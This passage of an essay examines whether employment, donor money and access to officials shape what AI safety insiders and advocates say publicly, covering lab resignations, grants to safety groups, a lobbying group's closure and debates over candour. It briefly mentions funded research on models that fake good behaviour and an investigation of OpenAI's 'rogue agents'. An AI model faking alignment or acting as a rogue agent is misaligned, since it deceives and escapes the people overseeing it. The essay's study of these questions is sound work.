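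Hubinger says he already saw a substantial chance of catastrophe at the start of 2024, so the belief was not new when he stated it more bluntly to a larger audience. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, points out that others had left AI companies with similar warnings, but this time important staff still at Anthropic publicly agreed.

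Private messages suggest that many more staff already agreed with Coxon. "Jacob took the group chat public," one Anthropic employee wrote to colleagues, and another said that Coxon had told the world "what we've all been saying". The messages, reproduced in The Irish Times, are among the few direct signs that company staff say different things in private and in public. They may not be representative, because worried people are the most likely to join a chat about AI risk, and the reporters spoke to a dozen employees at companies that employ thousands.

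Connor Leahy, ControlAI's US director, blamed the silence on fear of seeming too alarmist, so employers may not have been the cause. Leahy campaigns for regulation, which gives him a motive to believe that most insiders secretly agree with him. Still, his explanation accounts for the speed of the change better than company censorship does, because a fear of being the only one to speak can vanish as soon as somebody else speaks, while a company's rules on talking to journalists do not disappear in a day.

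Staff had also begun to organise. After the July attack, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind met to discuss what to do, and in September some urged their top executives to pause. One new group, the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, wants to strengthen safeguards and help workers "hold a company to its safety commitments". Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced it two days after Coxon resigned. She told people considering quitting that they could also ask how to use their leverage by staying.

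If the Coalition succeeds, it will give worried employees a way to act other than leaving, and give researchers a less biased record of what staff think. It also makes individuals harder to compare, because members of a group persuade one another.

So many people at rival companies spoke within about a week that their employers are unlikely to be the main cause. They had all seen the same incidents over the summer and, from 8 September, the reaction to Coxon. In a meeting that week, Altman told staff that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals, and Amodei published his call for a slower pace on 12 September. Staff spoke before these executives that week, but Anthropic had asked for a way to pause as early as June, so it's unclear whether staff were following executives or the reverse.

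### Richard Ngo's two views

Ngo changed more gradually, and he left a written record from before and after. In a 2023 debate about pausing AI, while he worked at OpenAI, he described two futures for the AI safety community. In one, it would know more about the newest models than anybody else, attract the best young researchers, and supply governments with competent people when the public demanded regulation. In the other, it would resemble the environmental movement, reaching more people but driving away experts. It might also block useful work on alignment, as some environmentalists oppose nuclear power.

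He thought campaigning for a pause risked bringing about the second future. He also thought it unreasonable to consider technical progress on alignment hopeless, because people have often underestimated how fast science can advance. But he did not defend racing, and in a later reply he wrote that he too would like AI development to go more slowly.

Ngo's comment opens with a note that he works at OpenAI. He added it within an hour, after another participant suggested it. That participant had once worked at Google and remembered becoming much more positive about advertising after starting there, then slowly more cynical after leaving, until they were back at roughly their 2018 view. This is an unusually clear account of a job influencing someone's views, because it covers the time before, during and after the job. But it is one person's memory, and it concerns advertising rather than the risk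 of extinction.

Critics made the same point to Ngo directly. One wrote that the first future he described depended on the judgement of people who would earn more and have less stressful lives if they reached certain conclusions. Another told him that AI companies' safety research helps them market themselves as responsible, and that he needed to consider this because he worked at one.

By 2026 Ngo had left OpenAI and was making a similar argument against the researchers who had helped build it. The timing suggests that his job had affected what he said, as he has partly admitted. But not all his doubts began after he left. One concerned Altman's plans to raise money for chip factories, which became news in early 2024, months before Ngo left.

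His views have also changed less than the two texts might suggest. In 2023 he said that the line between alignment and capabilities was too blurred to organise society around, and in 2026 he complains that researchers exploited the blur. He has not become a campaigner for a halt. But he has lost trust in the people who work at AI companies, including his former self, and a survey that asked only how hard he thinks alignment is and what he advocates would have missed that change.

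### What changed first

The table compares eight of these people. "Earlier concern" means evidence from before the job change or the public warning.

| Person | Earlier concern | Job change | Public warning or criticism | What seems to have changed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Posts at organisations worried about AI | Left OpenAI, spring 2024 | On leaving | Confidence in the employer |
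| Jacob Coxon | Since school | Left Anthropic, September 2026 | Same day, though he had signed a mild letter in July | Expectations about governments and speed |
| Joe Benton | Worked on safety | Left Anthropic, August 2026 | Two weeks later | Job, as far as the public record shows |
| Josh Engels | Long put loss of control above 20% | Left Google DeepMind, August 2026 | Three weeks later | Sense of urgency |
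| Alex Turner | Worked on alignment for years | Left Google DeepMind, June 2026 | Blog post about leaving, then support for Coxon | Unclear |
| Richard Ngo | Wanted slower development in 2023 | Left OpenAI | 2026 essay | Some doubts, then the job |
| Aidan Clark | None known | None | September 2026 | Belief |
| Evan Hubinger | Substantial risk estimates by early 2024 | None | September 2026 | Willingness to say it bluntly to the public |

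None of these people seems to have stopped worrying because of a job at an AI company. That doesn't show such changes of mind are rare, because someone who had been reassured would have had no reason to resign or issue a warning, and so would probably be missing from the table.

### Why public resigners are a poor sample

An invented company with 1,000 employees, 300 of whom want a halt, shows how far departures can mislead. In one year, 10% of those 300 leave, as do 2% of the other 700, so 30 of the 44 people who leave (68%) want a halt. Half of these 30 publish a warning, while only one of the other 14 writes anything about AI policy. Of the 16 people the public hears from, 15 want a halt. A newspaper reader would conclude that about 94% of insiders do, when the true share was 30% before anyone left and 28% among those who stayed.

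We can therefore infer very little from departures about what the remaining staff believe, and one year of departures barely changes a company's mix of opinions. Over a decade they could change it more, especially if worried people also stopped applying. Some people in AI safety fear this, so they want the most worried employees to stay.

Sharma, Benton and Coxon are three people from a workforce of about 5,600. Coxon's announcement reached more than 100 million people overnight, while people who leave an AI company for a start-up, a university or a rival rarely say what they think about extinction. Press accounts also blur the differences between the people they cover. The Indian Express, for example, gave Hubinger's estimate of above 10% as Coxon's reason for leaving.

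People also join the companies, usually with less publicity. Carlsmith and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, both went to Anthropic. Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit parent in the same month that Coxon, Benton and Engels published their warnings. Counting only departures or only arrivals would give a misleading picture of whether people who understand the danger are leaving or the companies are winning over their critics.

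Anthropic's stock market listing should eventually provide a better test of whether owning shares keeps people quiet. Staff usually have to wait some months after a listing before they can sell. If unsold shares have discouraged criticism, a larger fraction of the people who leave once they can sell should publish warnings than of those who left earlier. The number of departures alone would not settle this, because newly rich employees leave for many reasons.

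## Funders and the groups they pay for

Campaign groups also have staff to pay, and a few very rich donors cover much of the cost. This money may change what the groups say. It can also shape a debate without changing anyone's mind, if donors fund only groups that already agree with them and the other groups close.

### Where the money comes from

The largest private funder of AI safety work is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Smith (2026) reports in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that it had given away $7 billion by September 2026 and was on track to give $2 billion that year. Only part of this money goes to AI. About half of the 2026 total is a one-off sum for global health charities, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that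 investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*.

Coefficient's AI grants are still very large for such a small field. In November 2025 it awarded $36,566,000 to Redwood Research, Buck Shlegeris's organisation, for work on controlling models that may be misaligned and on models that fake good behaviour. That is more than the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Jaan Tallinn's main vehicle for giving, recommended for all its recipients in 2025. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists more than 80 awards in a round worth $34.33 million, of which about $29 million was for AI. Twelve evaluators score the applications, and Tallinn decides how far to defer to each of them. Almost $10 million of the total was pledged to match other donors' gifts, partly to make the recipients less dependent on him.

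Other donors are smaller or harder to measure. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) reports just over $1 million in grants over six months for projects on frontier AI risks. The Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn co-founded, makes grants and runs its own campaigns, including the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause.

Company money has gone mostly to research and elections. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, runs an AI Safety Fund of over $10 million, whose grantees include teams measuring the cybersecurity risks of AI agents (*Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*). Anthropic had given $20 million by March 2026 to Public First Action, which backs candidates who favour AI safety rules. Anthropic employees had given another $401,250 to the campaigns of four such politicians, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees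 say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* (2026).

A rival committee, Leading the Future, opposes strict AI rules. When it launched in August 2025, press reports put its initial funding at more than $100 million, from backers including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Brockman has since joined Sam Altman in proposing a cap on superintelligence, so the committee's position may no longer match the views of all its funders.

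Little philanthropic money reaches people who lobby for AI safety. A former employee of one lobbying group estimated in 2025 that advocacy received less than 3% of AI safety funding. American tax law is part of the reason, because donors can't deduct gifts to a 501(c)(4), the kind of non-profit that can lobby freely, and foundations often can't make such gifts at all. A donor who gives only to research may therefore be doing so for tax reasons rather than to avoid supporting a political demand.

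### Grants beside stances

The table lists eight groups with one fact about each group's funding. "Tallinn's fund" means the 2025 round, in which some awards depended on other people also giving.

| Group | What it asks for or does | Money on record |
|---|---|---|
| PauseAI US | Campaigns for a halt | Nothing from Coefficient, its director complains, and no listed award from Tallinn's fund |
| MIRI | Campaigns for a halt | $1,607,000 from Tallinn's fund, $1,392,000 of it as matching pledges |
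| Center for AI Policy (closed in 2025) | Lobbied for compulsory audits and a power to block unsafe models | Nothing from eight donors it approached in 2025 |
| Encode | Helped organise Pacing the Frontier | $516,000 from Tallinn's fund |
| Public First Action | Backs candidates who favour AI safety rules | $20 million from Anthropic |
| Palisade Research | Demonstrates dangerous behaviour in AI models to the public | $1,133,000 from Tallinn's fund, $928,000 of it as matching pledges |
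| METR | Evaluates models and investigates incidents | $548,000 from Tallinn's fund, $428,000 of it as matching pledges |
| Redwood Research | Develops safeguards and investigates incidents | $36,566,000 from Coefficient |

The table lists single awards, not budgets, so it can't show which group is richest. It does show that Coefficient made a very large award for technical work, while a campaign for a halt complains of getting nothing. A critic of Coefficient would expect this, but so would anyone who assumed that the funder thinks researchers can make AI safer and that a halt is unlikely or unwise. Coefficient also didn't choose a group that plays down the danger, since Shlegeris's estimate of the risk of an AI takeover is high.

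### Coefficient's ties to Anthropic

The charge that Coefficient favours Anthropic rests largely on Holden Karnofsky's ties to both. He co-founded Open Philanthropy and was its chief executive, then co-chief executive, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Holden Karnofsky*. He is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. In *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, Karnofsky explained that he was leaving Open Philanthropy because he no longer did much grant-making and people were confused about his part in its decisions. He said his marriage added to the confusion.

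Before joining Anthropic, he spent time at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, writing about companies' voluntary safety commitments. Anthropic hired him in January 2025 without announcing it, and confirmed the appointment to Fortune (2025) the following month. He works on the company's Responsible Scaling Policy and led its February 2026 revision, which dropped the pledge to halt.

Karnofsky's stated beliefs are more drastic than the policies he works on. In a discussion under his Carnegie announcement, he wrote that the world would pause AI development if it were up to him. He thought that nearly everything he advocated would, if it had any effect, reduce the value of the shares he is exposed to through his wife. He didn't expect this to reassure everyone, and he has declined to say how large her holdings are. By 2026 he was arguing for measures that let companies reduce risk without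 slowing down. He may think a pause is out of reach and want the best alternative, or his position may have narrowed what he asks for. He wrote about voluntary commitments before Anthropic employed him, which counts against the idea that the job changed his mind, but he was already married to its president.

Moskovitz, the main donor behind Coefficient, also invested in Anthropic, whose conduct some of Coefficient's grantees study. Anthropic (2021) named him as a participant in its $124 million funding round of May 2021, which Tallinn led.

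Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* requires anyone who investigates or recommends grants to keep a list of relevant relatives, partners, close friends, former employers, mentors and financial interests, and to update it at least once a year. Coefficient's lawyers then recommend how to handle any conflict, which may mean disclosing it to the other people who approve the grant, bringing in an independent reviewer or taking the staff member off the case. The policy discourages staff from sitting on grantees' boards and forbids them to trade shares on a restricted list. An earlier version, Open Philanthropy's *Conflict of Interest Policy (Summary)*, gave the example of a staff member whose spouse is an executive at a grantee. The current summary omits the examples but still requires staff to disclose family ties.

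These conflict-of-interest rules could stop a grant-maker from steering money to a spouse. They don't cover Moskovitz and Tuna, who are donors, and they don't limit where staff work after they leave. Staff disclose conflicts internally, so outsiders can't check how well the system works. No such policy could deal with a shared outlook. A grant-maker with no ties to Anthropic might turn down every campaign for a halt because they sincerely expect such campaigns to fail.

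There is some direct evidence that the donors' preferences matter. Coefficient's staff have written that Good Ventures, the foundation through which Moskovitz and Tuna give, is now open to a wider range of recommendations on right-of-centre AI policy. So it was less open before, and groups in that area had a harder time getting its money, whatever Coefficient's staff thought of their work. Coefficient has since taken on more outside donors, which makes Good Ventures' preferences less of a limit.

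Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, accuses Coefficient of not funding her group "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, told Smith that Coefficient was "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". Neither is neutral. The investigation of OpenAI's rogue agents, in which Redwood took part, is a poor test of their dispute because a harsh finding about OpenAI would not hurt Anthropic. A better test would be how Coefficient's grantees treat a comparable failure at Anthropic.

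### Gifts from Anthropic's staff

These ties may soon matter much more. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Transformer valued those pledges at $37.8 billion in early 2026, when the company was worth $380 billion, using a Forbes estimate that each founder held about 1.8% of it. In May Anthropic (2026) announced a valuation of $965 billion, which would make the pledges worth about $97 billion if the founders' stakes had not shrunk. The founders are not legally bound to give the money, and much of it may go to other causes, such as malaria.

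Even a small fraction of this money would transform AI safety, where $34 million is a large funding round. Many employees who have made similar pledges are likely to consult Coefficient or other advisers in the same circle. Karnofsky himself has pointed out that Anthropic's staff could become major donors to the non-profits that might review the company's safety claims. Anthropic's revised policy calls for reviewers with no financial interest in the company, but a reviewer funded by Anthropic employees has at least an indirect interest.

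Donations of AI company shares can influence the groups that depend on them even if donors give no instructions. A halt to AI development would probably reduce the value of those shares, and so the groups' budgets, which would give their staff a reason to prefer rules that let the companies keep growing. According to TNW, a crash in AI shares would also cut the money for scrutinising AI companies, perhaps just when the case for scrutiny was strongest.

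Recipients differ in how they have prepared for money from AI companies and their staff. METR refuses money from AI companies, their executives and the people it works with directly on major risk decisions, and says it has usually been stricter in practice. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which publishes Transformer, takes no money from frontier AI companies or their employees. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, accepts money from AI companies. As of March 2026, the Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI and MIRI had no published policy on gifts from AI company staff.

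Transformer's case suggests that a grant does not necessarily stop a publication from criticising its funder. Coefficient is Transformer's main funder, yet Transformer published Elmore's accusation and a long account of Coefficient's links to Anthropic. But mild criticism of a donor in an article is a weaker test than a campaign that threatens the donor's fortune.

### Jaan Tallinn

Tallinn has a stake in Anthropic, but he also funds groups that want AI development to stop or slow down. If they succeeded, his shares would probably lose much of their value.

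Jaan Tallinn's money did not make Anthropic agree with him. In 2023 he told Semafor he was disappointed that Anthropic and other AI companies he had funded had not signed the Future of Life Institute's letter, and complained of a "dissonance between privately being concerned and then publicly trying to avoid any steps" to address the problem. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that the company did not sign petitions as a matter of policy. Tallinn has said online that Anthropic could easily have raised the same sum without him. An investor the company can replace has little power over its stance, but most non-profits would find a donor much harder to replace.

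Tallinn's grants don't simply follow his own position. MIRI, which shares his wish for a halt, received less than 5% of the 2025 total. The Survival and Flourishing Fund also recommended $1,022,000 for a technology and security centre at the RAND Corporation and $777,000 for the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank. Encode's award confirms one of the ties that The Stanford Review alleged, but Pacing the Frontier, which Encode helped to organise, asked for far less than Tallinn wants. This suggests that he doesn't dictate his grantees' demands.

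The list of awards is an incomplete record of Tallinn's views, because he also gives money outside the fund. He can influence applicants without dictating anything, since he has published his priorities, which include speed limits on AI development, certification of data centres, liability laws and off-switches. An applicant will mention off-switches whether they already supported them or only want the grant.

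A small circle of people chooses the groups. One of the 2025 evaluators was Nate Soares, a leader of MIRI, which was itself an applicant. His track recommended $46,000 for MIRI, while a separate set of evaluators, including the blogger thezvi (Zvi Mowshowitz), recommended $1,561,000, so Soares's presence doesn't explain MIRI's award. But he was scoring groups that competed with MIRI for the same money, and people in that position may favour groups that think as they do even when they are trying to be fair.

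### The Center for AI Policy

Groups that lose their funding are a better test than groups that keep it, because losing funding forces a group to decide whether to change its message. The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) lobbied Congress for mandatory audits of the most advanced AI models, backed by a small government office that could block a model if its audit was inadequate. It did not ask for a pause. In under two years, with at most ten full-time staff, it held 406 meetings with congressional offices.

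In May 2025 Jason Green-Lowe, executive director of the Center for AI Policy, announced that the group would close within weeks unless it found new donors. It needed about $1.6 million a year and had $150,000 left. A year earlier, several donors had written six-figure cheques after a half-hour video call. In 2025 he got nothing from eight donors, including Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund and MIRI.

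According to Green-Lowe, none of the funders offered a specific criticism. Some said they had more promising options, some that politics no longer looked like an effective way to make AI safe, and some that other people had told them CAIP was not worth funding. He thought they were wrong and that the field spent far too little on advocacy. He was asking readers for money at the time, but the appeal failed and CAIP closed.

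The funders' side is mostly known second-hand. After CAIP closed, a former employee talked to several people familiar with AI safety funding, who mainly blamed the group itself for hiring too quickly, putting people in jobs that didn't suit them and lacking technical expertise. Its staff disagreed about strategy, and two members of the founding team left early. The former employee had assumed that funders opposed advocacy, but came to think that most of them just set a very high bar for it. Funders worried that a clumsy campaign might make AI a partisan issue, lock in a bad law, or take up time that officials could have given to a better group. This account deserves some weight, since its author had just lost a job and would have found it easier to blame only the donors.

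Several details fit poorly with the idea that donors punished CAIP for threatening AI companies. MIRI, which wants those companies to stop, also declined to fund CAIP, though it may have thought audits too weak or had no money to spare. Green-Lowe had been an effective altruist for 15 years, but that did not protect his group. Tallinn's fund had supported CAIP more than once. By November 2026 Dario Amodei was asking for compulsory tests and a power to block unsafe models, so CAIP's demands were within what Anthropic could accept, though donors in 2025 could not have known that.

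Accusations that donors were buying policy may also have helped to close a group that stated its demands openly. A government-relations specialist who knew Green-Lowe suggested that press coverage linking AI safety groups to their wealthy backers had made those backers warier of federal lobbying, but did not know whether this had affected any particular decision.

CAIP kept asking for compulsory audits to the end, but the shortage of money did affect its plans. With a donor's pledge of support, it was setting up a sister organisation that could take tax-deductible gifts, and it sought money for a separate project on chemical and biological risks. It also rewrote its model bill in April 2025 to rely more on private auditors and less on officials. Green-Lowe said this was to appeal to Republicans, so Congress is a more likely cause of the change than any donor.

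Funding can make a field milder without any group softening its demands. Suppose ten groups lobby on AI, five for strict laws and five for voluntary standards. Donors renew funding for all five of the milder groups but only two of the strict ones, and the other three close. Five of the remaining seven groups want voluntary standards, up from five of the original ten. None of the seven has changed its position, but an official who heard from them all would think the experts had become less worried.

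### What would show influence

The simplest evidence of funders' influence would be a group that changes its demands after a grant while similar groups without the grant do not. Comparing one group before and after a grant isn't enough, because events such as the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face can change every group's demands. A group that wants a grant may also soften its message before it applies, which makes it look as if the funder chose a group that already agreed with it. Draft proposals and correspondence with funders would help to distinguish influence from selection, but groups rarely publish them.

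MIRI's staff were pessimistic about alignment long before Tallinn's 2025 award. Alex Bores, one of the politicians Anthropic's staff support, sponsored New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, before Anthropic gave its $20 million to Public First Action, which backs him. In both cases donors supported people who already agreed with them, which suggests that they chose recipients for their views. The money could still influence recipients later, since a group that has used one grant to hire staff has more to lose when it applies for the next.

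Grant terms could also show whether funders constrain the groups they pay for. A clause that let a donor approve publications, or forbade criticism of a company, would be strong evidence of constraint. Nearly all the awards in Tallinn's 2025 round were for "general support", which lets the group decide how to spend the money. Coefficient's grant to Redwood was for named research topics. A ban on lobbying would be much weaker evidence of constraint, because a foundation may need one to comply with tax law.

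A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum has proposed tests of whether the coming gifts from Anthropic's staff will capture the AI safety field. If they do, the writer expects that within five years money derived from Anthropic shares will make up more than 40% of funding for AI safety non-profits, and that groups recommending binding limits on AI companies will grow more slowly than the rest. The writer will admit being wrong if most of the money instead comes from outside the industry and funded groups produce findings that lead to binding limits on Anthropic. These predictions are useful because the writer made them before most of the money arrived. But slower growth among stricter groups would show that donors choose among groups, not that anyone had changed what they say, and donors might have avoided those groups for the reasons that CAIP's critics gave.

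A researcher could record each group's demands now and in a few years, then compare how they changed in groups that accept money from Anthropic's staff and in groups, like METR, that restrict it. Groups that refuse the money may differ from the others to begin with, so the starting demands matter as much as the later ones. The researcher should also count how often each group criticises Anthropic and how often it criticises OpenAI for similar conduct, because a group could keep asking for the same laws while becoming gentler towards one company.

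## Access to policymakers and what advocates ask for in public

Advocates with secure funding still need officials to listen. Officials have little time and tend to meet people they find reasonable, so advocates may ask for less than they think is needed if they expect a strong demand to end the invitations. Such a constraint could affect executives and campaigners alike.

Asking for less can also be an honest choice. Suppose a campaigner thinks a halt would cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points and compulsory audits would cut it by one. If she thinks her efforts have a 2% chance of bringing about a halt and a 30% chance of bringing about audits, campaigning for a halt would cut the risk by an expected 0.2 points and campaigning for audits by 0.3. She would ask for audits even if asking for a halt would not affect her access to officials. If she came to think that speaking plainly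 could raise the chance of a halt to 5%, the expected cut from campaigning for one would rise to 0.5 points, and she should switch even though her view of alignment had not changed.

### What access is worth

The best evidence that clients pay for access to policymakers comes from commercial lobbying. In *Revolving Door Lobbyists*, Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2012) studied lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator. When that senator left office, the revenue these lobbyists generated fell by 24%. The drop was immediate and long-lasting, and larger if the senator had held powerful committee seats. The senator's departure didn't change what the lobbyists knew about policy, so their clients must have been paying partly for the connection.

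This shows that access is worth protecting, but not that anyone softens a demand to protect it. Political science research on pressure groups is more relevant to that question. It distinguishes insider groups, which officials regularly consult, from outsider groups, which rely on publicity and protest. A common account is that insiders keep their place by asking for things officials could plausibly grant. But officials may instead consult groups whose aims were modest to begin with, which would be a selection effect.

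AI companies can also get meetings because they have information that officials need, while campaign groups have much less to offer. In April 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic briefed staff of the House Homeland Security Committee on their new models' hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026). Anthropic had not released its model to the public, so the committee had few other ways to learn about it.

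Advocates can lose access to policymakers because of their reputation, whatever they ask for. *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Trump administration officials were sceptical of the groups best suited to evaluating AI models because of the groups' ideological leanings. Many evaluators had ties to effective altruism, and those ties nearly made outside evaluation unacceptable to Trump. Offering to test models is already one of the milder things an AI safety group can do, so softer demands would not have helped these groups much. They had more reason to play down their ties to effective altruism than to play down the dangers of AI.

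### The White House Accord

The companies with the most direct access to Trump signed one of the mildest agreements on offer. Executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, dated 29 September 2026. Under the accord, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*, companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor, and put an independent board committee in charge of the arrangement.

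Trump called the one-page document "morally binding", but it has no legal force. Eastland notes that Anthropic and OpenAI, among others, had already committed to independent evaluators. The text says it may make sense to turn the recommendations into law later.

The signatures on the Accord don't show what each executive wanted. Jensen Huang of Nvidia had recently said that the industry needed no new laws, while Dario Amodei had been asking for some. Amodei told reporters that the Accord was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump's leadership.

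Amodei's access to Trump changed quickly enough in September to allow a rough test. The Pentagon had earlier labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", according to CBS News' *Trump had private dinner with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). On 12 September Amodei called for outside evaluators to work permanently inside AI companies and for regulation that would keep capabilities in balance with safety. Trump replied that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, and mocked Amodei by name. The heads of OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Nvidia then attended a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping, but Amodei did not, according to TheWrap's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei to Meet With Trump After Calling for AI*. Three days later, on 27 September, Amodei had dinner alone with Trump, their first private meeting.

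If access made Amodei more restrained, he should have asked for less after that dinner. He did sign an agreement without the legal force he wanted, but his November proposal would still have made limits compulsory, so he had not dropped that demand in order to keep his access. He had also secured the meeting after two weeks of public disagreement with the president.

Amodei's case may not apply to others. He runs one of the world's most valuable companies, so a president has reasons to meet him even if he finds him irritating. Trump also had an election coming in November. Eastland cites a Quinnipiac University poll in which more than seven in ten voters preferred candidates who back stricter AI guardrails.

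### Blunt warnings in private meetings

ControlAI wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, and it still gets meetings with lawmakers. ControlAI (2026) reports that by March 2026 it had briefed 279 lawmakers and more than 90 US congressional offices, with fewer than 15 staff during the period the report covers. In Britain, more than 110 lawmakers support its campaign, and the House of Lords has held two debates on superintelligence. The group says it talks about extinction "without mincing words". According to the page on its American work, it briefs members of Congress and their staff on the need for a global ban.

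In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, ControlAI policy adviser García Martínez describes briefing more than 70 members of the UK Parliament and the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures between late 2024 and May 2025. She approached many of them without an introduction. One in three signed a statement that mentioned extinction, although people had told ControlAI before the briefings began that lawmakers never would. ControlAI now puts the British figure at about one in two, which could reflect better briefings, growing public worry or both.

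She measures success by signatures, introductions to colleagues and offers to host events, not by compliments, because parliamentarians are polite to everyone. Several of the people she met said that technology companies often lobbied them about AI's benefits and that it was refreshing to hear about the risks.

But the statement asked for less than ControlAI wants. Its signatories acknowledged the concern that AI poses an extinction risk and called for "targeted regulation" of the most advanced systems, which a supporter of compulsory audits could also accept. The British results are good evidence that officials will listen to advocates who talk about extinction, but weaker evidence that they would support a ban.

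ControlAI also relies on the credibility of the companies it wants to restrain. García Martínez writes that she lacks the authority to convince anyone just by claiming that AI could cause extinction, so she shows lawmakers the 2023 statement on extinction risk, signed by Geoffrey Hinton, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis. When a lawmaker suspects the chief executives of hype, she points to Hinton, who left Google to speak out, and to staff who were willing to give up shares.

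These figures come from a campaign group's own report, which also invites donations. The lawmakers who accepted a briefing may have been the most open to persuasion, and a backbencher gives up little by signing. By March 2026 the campaign's main legislative result in Britain was a proposed amendment to a cybersecurity bill. Still, the figures are some evidence against the idea that alarming language keeps advocates from meeting lawmakers. The Center for AI Policy, which asked policymakers for much less, also got hundreds of meetings and still had to close.

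### Fellows in government offices

Some people who worry about AI have worked as government staff. In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding AI policy fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Critics in the article feared that a billionaire's money was shifting officials' attention from AI's present harms to speculative ones, and towards licensing rules that could protect established companies.

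Fellows are poor subjects for a study of advocacy stances. They work for the office that hosts them and can't run a campaign from it, so their public silence is weak evidence of what they believe. Donors may have learned from the coverage that visible access is risky.

### Appeals to the public

Team Human began its campaign on 3 October 2026, four days after the Accord. It recruited online video creators, who asked their followers to sign a short statement that ends by calling for "a global slowdown through international agreements". The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that supports the campaign, says it will deliver the signatures to legislators. It also says the creators have more than 300 million subscribers between them, but the real audience is smaller because many people subscribe to several channels.

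The demand is stronger than the one in Pacing the Frontier, which did not call for a slowdown. The access explanation predicts this difference, since someone who makes science videos has no meetings with officials to lose. But the Center for AI Safety backed the stronger demand even though policy advice is part of its work, so it does have access to lose. Its newsletter reported the launch and the Accord in the same issue (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026, *AISN #83*).

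Public campaigns can also help advocates get access to policymakers. ControlAI says British and American voters have sent their lawmakers more than 160,000 messages about superintelligence through its website, and García Martínez takes opinion polls to her meetings because politicians engage more readily with subjects their constituents care about. A group that expects voter pressure to get it meetings with officials has no reason to soften its public demands for the sake of access.

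### The dispute over candour

Nate Soares of MIRI thinks people who hide their fears from officials are making a mistake about politics. *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (Soares, 2025) describes a dinner with an elected official in late 2024 at which he had urged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest claim any of them made was that future AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official answered, "My worries are much bigger than that", and said that self-improving AI might wipe everyone out, perhaps starting within three years.

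Soares argues that officials notice when a speaker seems ashamed of a belief, and then treat the belief as shameful. He also thinks a speaker who talks about bioweapons when their real fear is superintelligence seems evasive and uses up a meeting that could have dealt with the main danger.

Soares makes the same argument about SB 1047, the vetoed Californian bill. He had advised its drafters to say openly that AI could cause extinction and to write stronger rules to match. A friend who helped draft the bill concluded from the veto that it had been slightly too controversial and might have passed in a weaker form. Soares points instead to the reactions of Senator Ted Cruz and J. D. Vance, who talked about competition with China and the protection of big companies. He thinks they took the bill for ordinary regulation of a new industry because that is what it looked like. He admits that he and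 his friend each read the same events as support for what they already believed.

Buck Shlegeris agreed that nobody should sound ashamed of their concerns, but thought a stronger bill would have been easier to attack and less likely to pass. He could not think of anyone who opposed the bill but would have supported a stricter one, least of all the AI companies and investors who lobbied against it. He also thought Washington had become more receptive almost entirely because AI had improved, so candour that worked in 2025 might have failed in 2023. Soares replied that congressional staff had been receptive when he began meeting them in summer 2023. He recalled telling the drafters that his version was less likely to pass but would do more for the public debate, though he said this memory could be hindsight.

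Soares's evidence is limited because he was promoting a book, asking readers to preorder it, and could not share the details of private dinners. Most elected officials he approached for an endorsement declined to comment. By April 2026, however, some lawmakers were raising the subject themselves. Members' discussion at a House subcommittee roundtable that month turned to existential fears, according to Office of Rep. Min's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026). This makes candour look safer now, but Shlegeris's explanation, that the technology changed officials' minds, accounts for the lawmakers' openness equally well.

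A participant in the discussion under Soares's post also gave a reason for restraint unrelated to access. The participant, who found a 25% risk more plausible than 90%, would not tell officials that AI development is ridiculous and should stop, because a badly designed stop could make things worse. The participant compared saying this to officials with what Iranian leftists did when they said, correctly, that the Shah's regime should end, without knowing what would replace it.

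Another participant replied that many people in the field privately wish AI development would stop but tell outsiders that stopping is naive. The first admitted having sometimes done this, and now tries to mention the wish as well. The gap between belief and public statement seems to have been caused by the difficulty of explaining a complicated view, not by fear of losing meetings. Soares suspects a third cause, that people who feel uncomfortable contradicting a consensus mistake their discomfort for a prediction that officials will react badly.

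### What people ask for in private

If advocates hold back to keep their access to policymakers, we would expect them to ask for more in private than in public, and to become bolder if they lose access. The first prediction may fail even if access matters. A private meeting spares the official embarrassment, but an advocate who fears sounding extreme has most to lose there. The guests at Soares's dinner held back in private, in front of the person whose good opinion they wanted. It is better to compare what advocates tell officials with what they tell colleagues they trust.

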